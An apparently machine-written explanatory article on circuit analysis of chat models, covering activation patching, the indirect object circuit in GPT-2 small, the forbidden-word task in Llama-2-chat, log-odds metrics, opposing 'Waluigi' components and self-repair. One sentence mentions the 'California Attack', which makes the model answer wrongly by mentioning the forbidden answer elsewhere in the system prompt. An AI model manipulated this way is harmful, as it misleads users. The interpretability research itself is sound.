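# Obstacles to explaining chat models by analysing their components

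## What component-level circuit analysis is

Component-level circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a language model produces one behaviour. The analyst finds the components (attention heads and MLP layers) that produce the behaviour, works out what each one does, and tests the explanation by experiment. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow.

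The aim is to understand how a network makes decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts this as achieved when someone can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The best-known successes involve small models and simple tasks, and chat models, the kind most people use, have proved harder to understand.

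### From text to a probability for the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads followed by one MLP layer. Each of these components computes a new vector from the current ones and adds it to the running total, which is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,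 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Since components can only add, a later one can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. This account is still standard, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states it as a formal proposition.

At the last position, after the last layer, the total is therefore

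final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

The model rescales this vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

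Component-level analysis depends on the fact that multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results. An analyst can therefore multiply a single head's output by the unembedding matrix's column for "Paris" to see how much that head adds directly to the logit of "Paris". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The method requires treating the rescaling factor as a constant, and it misses the head's effects through later components, which can be most of its total effect.

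### What heads and MLP layers compute

An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It does so in two separable computations. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends: it derives a query vector from the current position and a key vector from each position up to and including the current one, scores every pair by their dot product, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes when it attends somewhere. For current position *i* and source position *j*,

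head output at *i* = sum over *j* of (attention weight from *i* to *j*) × (vector at *j*) × (OV matrix).

The separation between where a head attends and what it writes makes heads easier to study, but it also limits how precisely a head can adjust predictions. Elhage and colleagues give an example from a one-layer model. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes when it attends to "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". This probably helps the model on balance, even though raising the probability of the two wrong phrases is a bug.

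An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. It contains thousands of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern, passes the result through a non-linear function to get its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. A component-level analysis usually treats the whole layer as a single component, which is coarse. Researchers have had difficulty with MLP layers from the start. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their models and said they had had much less success with them.

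### Chat models and system prompts

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions in a conversation. This changes the numbers inside the components but not the architecture, so the same tools apply in principle.

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the turns. The sequence often begins with a system prompt, which is text that the developer or operator places before the user's first message to give general instructions, such as what tone to take. Every attention head can attend to the system prompt, so an explanation worked out under one system prompt may not carry over to another.

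### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, with their connections, that an analyst claims is responsible for a given behaviour. To support this claim, the analyst has to intervene on the model and see what changes.

Ablation is a blunter intervention that removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This is crude because later components may depend on the average output as a constant, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which removes what varies between those inputs and keeps what they share. An analyst can also substitute the component's output on a single other input.

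That last substitution is a form of activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run of the model with its output from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a question about a landmark. It takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the answer is "Paris". The analyst saves the output of every component.
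2. **Corrupted run.** The model receives "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". The analyst records the logits.
3. **Patched run.** The model receives "The Colosseum is in" again, but the analyst overwrites the output of one component with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

If "Paris" gains on "Rome" in the patched run, the component carries information that matters for the choice between them. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

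score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

For example, if the difference is +4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the component scores 2/8, or 0.25. The analyst repeats the patched run for every component and ranks the components by score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) still uses this method, with the same normalised score, to study how language models count letters in words.

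The result depends a good deal on how the analyst sets up the experiment. Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum can expose components that handle the landmark, but it misses any component that only registers that the answer should be a place, because that is true of both sentences. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods identified different sets of important heads, and that on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, peak importance was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They recommend swapping words, because noise can push the model into states that no ordinary text would produce.

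The three runs above test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, by putting clean activations into a corrupted run. An analyst can also test whether the component is necessary, by putting corrupted activations into a clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads feed a third, which needs input from only one of them. Corrupting one in a clean run has no effect, since the other still works, while restoring one in a corrupted run has a large effect. If the third head needs both, the pattern reverses. A component that shows no effect in one kind of test may therefore still be part of the circuit.

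### The indirect object identification circuit

The standard example of success is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name got an average probability of 49%, and much of the remaining probability went to words that were neither name.

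One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Kevin Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do something close to this. The researchers worked backwards from the output, first looking for heads that directly changed the logits. For this they used path patching, a variant of activation patching that limits the patch's effect to chosen paths through the network. They then looked for heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input. The 26 heads fall into seven groups by role.

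| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, and so signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
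| Name mover heads | 3 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The evidence for some of these roles is quite specific. The name movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built sentences that separated two possible signals, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Both affected the logit difference, but position had more than twice the effect. Adding the two effects predicted the logit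 difference with an average error of 7%.

They then tested the circuit in three ways that later work adopted. Below, *F* is the average logit difference, *M* is the whole model, and *C* is the circuit, meaning the model with every other attention head mean-ablated.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. The whole model's score, *F*(*M*), was 3.56, and the circuit's score, *F*(*C*), was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the original. Because the MLP layers stayed in place throughout, this figure reflects only the choice of heads and is less impressive than it sounds.

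**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. A model might have two separate routes to the answer, and a circuit containing only one of them would still be faithful. To check for this, the researchers removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared their performance. The two performed alike when the set was random or contained all the heads in a role. But the circuit failed the test when the researchers searched for sets that would make their performance differ, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original effect.

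**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. All 26 heads passed, meaning that each changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a low threshold, and some heads barely met it.

Faithfulness alone proves little about a circuit. Kevin Wang and colleagues tried a smaller, naive version of their circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than that of their proposed circuit. Only the completeness test showed that the naive version was the worse account, and both circuits did about equally badly under the deliberate search. The problem is partly self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. When all three name movers were removed, the logit difference fell by only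 5%.

The circuit did yield a prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they added an extra mention of John instead, which lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

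This remains one of the most thorough accounts of a behaviour in a language model, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, while removing all of them after the first destroyed the ability, and nobody in the study worked out what these layers contribute. The work dates from 2022 and concerns a small model with no chat training. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does, largely because so much is known about it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that such tasks make the method look easier to apply elsewhere than it is, because researchers chose them for being easy to define and study.

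A model's heads and layers may also not match the divisions in its computation. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions and relying on only a few being active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Attention heads can have mixed roles too.

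### The task, and what gets in the way

Explaining a chat model in this way takes four steps. The analyst chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it, ranks the components by their effect on it, explains what each important component does, and tests the explanation as a whole. Tony Wang, Miles Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, tried this on Llama-2-chat, a chat model from Meta, to find out how it avoids a word it has been told not to say, and they met three obstacles:

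- The work is spread over many components.
- Those components do it in different ways.
- Many of them follow rules of thumb that fail on some inputs.

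## Choosing a behaviour and measuring it

Before looking at any component, the analyst has to decide which prompts to run and what to measure. The behaviour should show in a single token, because the sum of component outputs explains only the next token. The analyst also needs a metric that turns the model's output into a number, and pairs of prompts that differ in one respect to compare using patching.

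Kevin Wang and colleagues designed the indirect object task to meet these conditions. Finding a behaviour that meets them in a chat model can take much of the effort. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to call a tool, such as a code runner, or answer in text. The prompts run to several hundred tokens and mix role instructions, tool descriptions and format templates, any of which might affect the decision. But Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, starts every tool call with the same special marker, so the decision shows in the first token it generates. The researchers also found that changing one verb in a coding request could change the decision. A request to "write" a function often triggers a tool call, while a request to "discuss" the same function can get a text reply. They used this finding to build 500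 pairs of prompts, each pair differing in a single verb.

### The forbidden fact task

Tony Wang and colleagues were interested in conflicts between instructions. Developers train chat models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. The forbidden fact task creates a much smaller conflict, between truthfulness and obedience, which the model has to resolve in a one-word answer.

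The system prompt describes "an obedient assistant" that answers truthfully in a single word with no punctuation, and then names a word the assistant may not say. The user's message is the start of a factual sentence, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model cannot be both truthful and obedient, so the prompt is called competing. If the forbidden word is another state, such as "Florida", or an unrelated word, such as "floor", the prompt is non-competing, because the model can obey by telling the truth. Without the single-word requirement, the model could talk around the forbidden word, and the behaviour could not be measured at a single token.

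A competing prompt and a non-competing one differ only in the forbidden word. The model has to recall where the bridge is in both cases, so comparing them cancels out most of the machinery for recalling facts and leaves the machinery for suppressing the answer. However, only the competing prompt contains "California", so the two differ in whether they mention the answer, not just in whether they forbid it. This matters because the same team later made the model answer wrongly by mentioning California elsewhere in the system prompt (the California Attack).

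The dataset has 2,634 prompts. The facts come from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements that other researchers built for testing edits to a model's knowledge. CounterFact lists a false answer of the same type beside each true one, and this supplies the wrong word to forbid. Tony Wang and colleagues kept a fact only if it passed two filters:

- The model gave the correct answer more than 50% probability when the prompt forbade some other word.
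- Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds at least 100-fold.

Forbidding the correct answer instead of a wrong one lowered the correct answer's base-10 log-odds by 3.055 on average, which is equivalent to dividing its odds by more than 1,000. An answer that starts at 99% probability would end at about 8%.

### Why log-odds

The obvious metrics are the probability of the correct answer and the logarithm of that probability. Both lose information at the extremes, which is where a model often is when it completes a well-known fact. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and it stays sensitive at both ends. Here are two changes, one near certainty and its mirror image near zero, on each scale:

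| Change | Probability | Natural log of probability | Log-odds (natural) | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9999% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +9.22 | +4.00 |
| 1% to 0.0001% | −0.01 | −9.21 | −9.22 | −4.00 |

To raise an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999% while all other logits stay fixed, a component has to raise the answer's logit by 9.22. That is a large change inside the model, but the probability and log-probability barely increase. The log-probability does increase substantially when the probability starts near zero, so equal increases in the logit can produce very different increases in log-probability.

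The match between 9.22 in the logit and 9.22 in the log-odds is a small theorem: adding *c* to one token's logit, with the others fixed, shifts that token's log-odds by exactly *c*. Write *z* for the token's logit and *S* for the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. The softmax function gives

*p* = e^*z* / (e^*z* + *S*), so *p*/(1 − *p*) = e^*z* / *S*, and log-odds = *z* − ln *S*.

Adding *c* to *z* leaves *S* alone, so the log-odds rises by *c*. (In base 10 the shift is *c* divided by 2.303.)

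The logit difference used in the indirect object task has much the same advantage, but it requires a specific alternative to the answer, such as "John" against "Mary". Log-odds compares the answer with all the alternatives combined, which suits a model that is forbidden to say "California" but can say anything else.

Tony Wang and colleagues also interpret the measure using Bayes' rule, under which each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a claim. Each component is then a piece of evidence for or against the answer. This interpretation is only partly right, because a real component changes many logits at once, which changes *S* too, and separate effects need not add up. The researchers found that the components acted "somewhat independently", which was good enough to rank them and attribute the suppression to 35 of them.

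A drawback of log-odds is that a large effect may change nothing a user could notice. The average cut lowers an answer's probability from 99% to 8%, but from 99.9999% only to 99.9%, where the model will still say "California". The analyst has to check separately whether the behaviour changed.

### What the filters remove

Keeping only strong effects has a good technical justification. Patching scores and faithfulness scores usually divide by the gap between the two prompts in a pair, and if the gap is small, the result is mostly noise. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives an example from a multiple-choice marketing question, where the metric was the probability of the correct option minus the average for the wrong ones. The whole model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on a corrupted version of it, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives the circuit a faithfulness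 of 2.15, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The paper proposes a bounded score that counts any deviation from the model, in either direction, as a loss, and this circuit gets 0. That seems a better answer than 2.15, but because the gap is only 0.12, a small change in the circuit's output can still move it from one end of the scale to the other.

The filter also removes the cases where the instruction doesn't work, which are the ones a developer would most like to understand. The average over the remaining facts cannot be weaker than −2, however the model handles facts in general.

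Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied forbidden words in another chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and kept the cases where the model used the word anyway. Each of the 2,500 prompts calls for one word. Rana measured the probability that the model would give that word without any prohibition, then added the prohibition and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when the initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In that upper range, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on prompts where the model complied and by only 0.19 where it failed. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a failure is a case where the word stayed likely. A fall of 0.19 from 0.95, for example, leaves the probability at 0.76 and cuts the word's odds only six-fold, so a 100-fold filter would exclude this case.

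Keeping both successes and failures in the dataset also guards against false explanations. In Rana's data, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish the two. An analyst who had only the failures could not make this comparison, and might conclude that naming the word primes the model to say it. The first version of Rana's paper did not make the comparison.

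Filtering can also make an intervention look stronger than it is elsewhere. From the filtered verb pairs, Gong and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's internal states on "write" and "discuss" prompts. Adding this vector at layer 24 produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" prompt, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" prompt. In realistic customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools available, adding the same vector produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls. A random vector of the same length did almost nothing, so the effect is real and carries over, though it is much weaker. Subtraction still stopped 93.1% of calls on single requests that implied a need for a tool but contained no command, which suggests that long conversations weaken the effect more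 than new wording does.

### An unnatural task

A commenter on the public write-up of the forbidden fact project argued that the model has probably seen few games that require a one-word answer and forbid a particular word. Its mechanism presumably serves a broader purpose, such as avoiding certain words in certain settings while still making sense, so some complexity, including effects on related words, would be unsurprising. The commenter also thought "California" was an odd word to forbid and wondered whether the mechanism would work better on words that people often forbid.

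One of the researchers replied that it was a good point, but that most of what people ask language models to do is unnatural in this sense, because it requires a lot of generalisation from the training data. The researcher left whether it matters here as an empirical question for future work. This is a fair defence of studying odd instructions, but it leaves open whether the untidy circuit the team found is typical of how the model follows prohibitions or results from using a mechanism outside its normal range. Rana's prompts are more varied, but they also require a single word, so they don't settle the question.

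### Templates and token positions

Every prompt in the forbidden fact dataset follows one template, so the forbidden word always comes at the same point in the system prompt. On these prompts, an attention head that finds the word by its position would behave just like one that finds it by what the prompt says about it. Distinguishing the two requires prompts with a different layout.

Automated methods have a related problem when the layout of the prompts varies. These methods score every edge, meaning every connection from one component's output to another component's input, usually with a fast approximation to patching called edge attribution patching. An edge has a separate effect at each token position. Positions are hard to match across prompts of different lengths, so researchers commonly add up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware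 Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that this distorts the ranking in two ways. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the edge ranks at the bottom despite being important. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a single large effect.

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, both errors changed which edges ranked in the top 1%. Letting opposite signs cancel changed 17.1% of that list, whereas lists made by one method from different samples of the data differed by 3.9%. Overrating widespread small effects changed 17.5% of the list, compared with 3.6% between samples.

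To fix this, they score each edge separately at each position, including the edges that run from one position to another through attention. On a task where the model must complete the second year in a sentence about how long a war lasted, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as the older kind, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of that reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position has to include an edge at every position or at none.

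In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of varying length with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. The subject span might be "War" in one prompt and the longer "Black Plague" in another, and the analyst adds up the scores within each span. Writing schemas by hand is slow, so the researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, draft and apply them, with a hint about which tokens mattered most to the model under study. In their experiments, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-made schemas. The method requires every example to have the same spans in the same order, which is harder to arrange for conversations than for sentences about wars. The two models tested, GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, are not chat models.

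### Longer answers, tool names and written reasoning

Most of what people want from a chat model takes more than one token. Yet almost all work in mechanistic interpretability uses tasks with one-token answers, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). For longer answers, researchers usually score the first token and assume that it represents the rest.

Scoring a circuit on only the first token of an answer can give a different result from scoring it on the whole answer. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) rescored its own circuits, which had been found from first tokens, on complete answers. Where the expected output was "2 * 5", for instance, the original metric had covered only the "2". The results on two spelling tasks stayed broadly similar, but the circuit for one of the mathematics tasks was less faithful.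 The test covered only existing circuits, and a search that used whole answers from the start might have found different ones.

Scoring only the first token of an answer can fail badly when the answer is a tool name. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to switch a model's choice of tool by adding a vector to its internal state. Several tools in their list had names starting with "get", such as one for weather and one for news, and a first-token metric cannot tell these apart. As the list grew from 15 tools to 150, success measured by first token stayed near 100%, while success measured by full name fell from 63–75% to 20–25% across three models. At least 90% of the misses began with the right word but named the wrong tool. A more basic problem is that a model may not begin its answer with the tool's name. In the controlled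 tests, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves so that the name had to come next. On a standard benchmark of function calls, where the model wrote the whole answer, its first token was rarely part of the name.

The obvious fix is to score the whole answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models that take images read values off bar charts, adds up log-probabilities:

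score of answer = sum over its tokens of log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer).

The analyst feeds the model the answer one token at a time, records the probability the model assigns to each token, and compares the total for the right answer with the total for a rival. Patching then works as before, with the same normalised score. This method suits a number or a name, but the analyst must know the exact wording in advance, and an open question has many acceptable answers. Rana had a milder version of this problem even with single words, and had to add up the probabilities of "Paris" in different capitalisations, with and without a leading space, while excluding "Parisian".

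Written reasoning is harder still, because many chat models now write out a chain of thought before answering, and each token they write becomes input for the next. Gong and colleagues switched this mode off so that the first token would show the decision. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studies the reasoning itself. The model's solutions to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and the paper argues that analysing a single pass is too fine-grained for text of this kind, so it analyses sentences instead. To measure how much a sentence matters, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept the continuations in which the model wrote something different in the sentence's place, and compared their final answers with those from the first set. Sentences that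 set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier step mattered more than those that carried out calculations. *Thought Branches* (2025) goes further and calls interpretation from a single chain of thought "fundamentally inadequate", because the model could have written many others from the same prompt.

Resampling measures behaviour much closer to what users see, but it ranks sentences rather than components. Bogdan and colleagues had to analyse attention separately to study the components. They found heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and removing these heads hurt accuracy more than removing heads at random.

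## Ranking the components and allowing for compensation

Once a behaviour has a number attached to it, the analyst can look for the components that produce it. Tony Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, as Kevin Wang and colleagues had done for indirect objects. Whatever Llama-2-chat does to avoid the forbidden word has to show in the final vector at the last token position, and that vector is a sum of component outputs. In the smallest version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, the sum has 1,057 terms:

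1 token embedding + 1,024 attention heads (32 layers × 32 heads) + 32 MLP layers.

### First-order patching

To score each term, the researchers ran the model on a competing and a non-competing prompt about the same fact and saved every component's output from both runs. They then took the non-competing sum, replaced one term with its counterpart from the competing run, and computed the answer's probability from the altered sum. Write *r*ᵢ(nc) and *r*ᵢ(c) for the output of component *i* on the non-competing and the competing prompt, and LO(*v*) for the log-odds of the correct answer when the final vector is *v*. The score is

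importance of *i* = average over prompt pairs of [ LO( *r*ᵢ(c) + sum over *j* ≠ *i* of *r*ⱼ(nc) ) − LO( sum over all *j* of *r*ⱼ(nc) ) ].

The first term in the brackets is the log-odds after the swap, and the second is the log-odds before it. A score of −0.3 in base 10 means swapping in this component roughly halves the answer's odds. Suppressors have negative scores, and components that favour the forbidden answer have positive ones.

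This method keeps the outputs of later components fixed and reruns only the final rescaling and the softmax, whereas ordinary activation patching lets later components compute new outputs from the changed vector. The score therefore measures only a component's direct effect on the output, so the researchers call the method first-order. They chose it because they wanted to treat the components as separate pieces of evidence whose log-odds add up, which would not work if the components reacted to one another.

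### How many components it takes

With the components ranked from the strongest suppressor down, the researchers swapped in the first, then the first two, and so on. The top 35, made up of 28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers, lowered the answer's odds as much on average as swapping in all 1,057, which simply reproduces the competing run. The two larger versions of the model gave similar results:

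| Model | Average suppression (base-10 log-odds) | Components needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3.055 | 35 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.26 | 36 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 3.78 | 34 |

It is mildly encouraging that the number does not grow in the larger models, which have many more components, but it is still a large number to explain. The whole indirect object circuit has 26 heads, and only some of those write to the output directly. In Llama-2-7b-chat, 35 components act at this last step alone, and the analyst has yet to find the ones that determine which word they suppress. If the 35 contributed equally, each would cut the answer's odds by less than a fifth.

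The count is also uncertain. The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Tony Wang and colleagues gives a count of 41 out of the same 1,057 components in the same model. The procedure adds components in order of their separate effects and does not search for the smallest sufficient set. The match holds on average, so a particular prompt may need more or fewer components.

The cumulative curve gives another reason for caution. It has to end at the full effect, because by then every component comes from the competing run. The researchers report that suppression drops sharply at the very end, when the components that raise the answer's odds are added. Suppression must therefore have risen above its full level before the drop. This means that components ranked below 35 also suppress the answer, and the opposing components cancel the excess. The 35 are only the strongest suppressors, counted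 up to the point where together they match the net effect.

The sum of the components' separate scores is less than the suppression from swapping the components in together. The gap is small for the first few components and grows as more are swapped in, and it is smaller in the 13b and 70b models. In first-order patching, later components are not affected by the swap, so the gap must come from the final rescaling or from the way log-odds combine.

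An example illustrates the second cause. Tony Wang and colleagues noticed that suppression also affects words close to the answer. If the model's top choices without the prohibition are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" typically produces "Tennis". Suppose "Football" has a logit of 10, "Futbol" 5 and "Tennis" 2, no other word matters, and each component lowers both football words by 3. One component reduces the natural log-odds of "Football" by only 0.64, because its main rival, "Futbol", falls too. Two components reduce them by 3.00 in total, because the main rival is then "Tennis", whose logit has not changed. A component that looks weak when tested alone may therefore have a large effect alongside others.

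### Components that push the other way

The researchers call the components that make the forbidden word more likely "Waluigi components". The name comes from an essay by Cleo Nardo, who proposed that training a language model towards a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. On this view, a model that can obey a prohibition will also have components that work against it.

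A commenter on the public write-up, who had worked on copy suppression in GPT-2 small, was hesitant about the name. Attention heads in that model that seemed to oppose a particular task turned out to adjust the model's confidence in general. The components in Llama-2 might likewise raise a forbidden word's probability from one in a hundred thousand to one in a thousand, without being able to make the model say it.

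Calibration of this kind could produce the positive scores even if the prohibition had no effect on the components. For example, a component might always push down whichever word the model currently favours. In the non-competing run the model favours "California", so the component pushes it down hard. In the competing run other components have already lowered "California", so it pushes less. Swapping that weaker push into the non-competing run raises the odds of "California", so the component gets a positive score.

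More recent work shows that opposition between components is common in ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, it averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers, so each layer partly reversed what the one before had added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern also occurs in instruction-tuned models, but it first appears during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was missing after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

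This makes the calibration reading more plausible, because a model can evidently acquire opposing parts without learning prohibitions. It does not settle the matter for Llama-2, whose components and task are different. Examining the same components on prompts that forbid nothing would be a direct test. If they still push down the favoured word, the Waluigi reading is not needed to explain their behaviour.

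Opposing components make it hard to judge a circuit. If the supporting components add 10 to a logit difference and the opposing ones subtract 5, a circuit with half of the supporting components and none of the opposing ones can reproduce the model's total of 5 and look complete. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. As a partial remedy, they mention comparing the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure counts a deviation in either direction as an error, but it is also affected by changes unrelated to the task.

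### The Hydra effect

When an analyst removes a component, a later component that was counteracting it may stop doing so, and the output then changes less than expected. Other components may also take over some of the removed component's function. Both effects are forms of self-repair, which is why the indirect object circuit worked almost as well without its three main heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, the collection that also supplied the forbidden facts, and compared two measures of a layer's importance to the model's top answer:

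- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond. They averaged over 15 such replacements.

On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This is unexpected, since removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information.

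To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In their main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP layers normally push down the top answer, which they call erasure, and that these layers push it down less when an attention layer that supported the answer is removed.

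They illustrate the two mechanisms with a two-part model, *y* = *x* + *f*, in which *x* is an early component's contribution and *f* is a later component's. If *f* = −*x*, the later component erases the earlier one's contribution, and *y* is zero whether or not *x* is present. If *f* is zero while *x* is intact but takes *x*'s original value when *x* is removed, the later component repairs the loss, and *y* doesn't change. Removing *x* has no visible effect in either case, even though its contribution reached the output in the second.

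Real compensation was strongest in the middle layers, but even there the Hydra effect and the reduced erasure together restored only about 70% of the lost logit. The relation between direct effect and compensation was fairly regular, and a linear fit explained 92% of the variance for attention layer 23 of 32. At later layers, less of the compensation came from other attention layers and more from the MLP layers, which accounted for nearly all of it at layer 23.

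Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model also compensates, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

### Repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several model families and used general text, including a million tokens for the Pythia-1B model. They defined self-repair as

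self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was much less consistent than the layer-level results suggest. The model could recover almost entirely from losing a head on one token and hardly at all from losing the same head on another, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal. An analyst therefore cannot apply a standard correction, such as dividing every measured effect by 0.3.

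Some of the repair comes from the final rescaling. The model divides the last vector by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head that agreed with the other components makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Let *S* be the scaling factor before the removal and *S′* the factor after it. With no later heads or MLP layers to respond,

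change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect.

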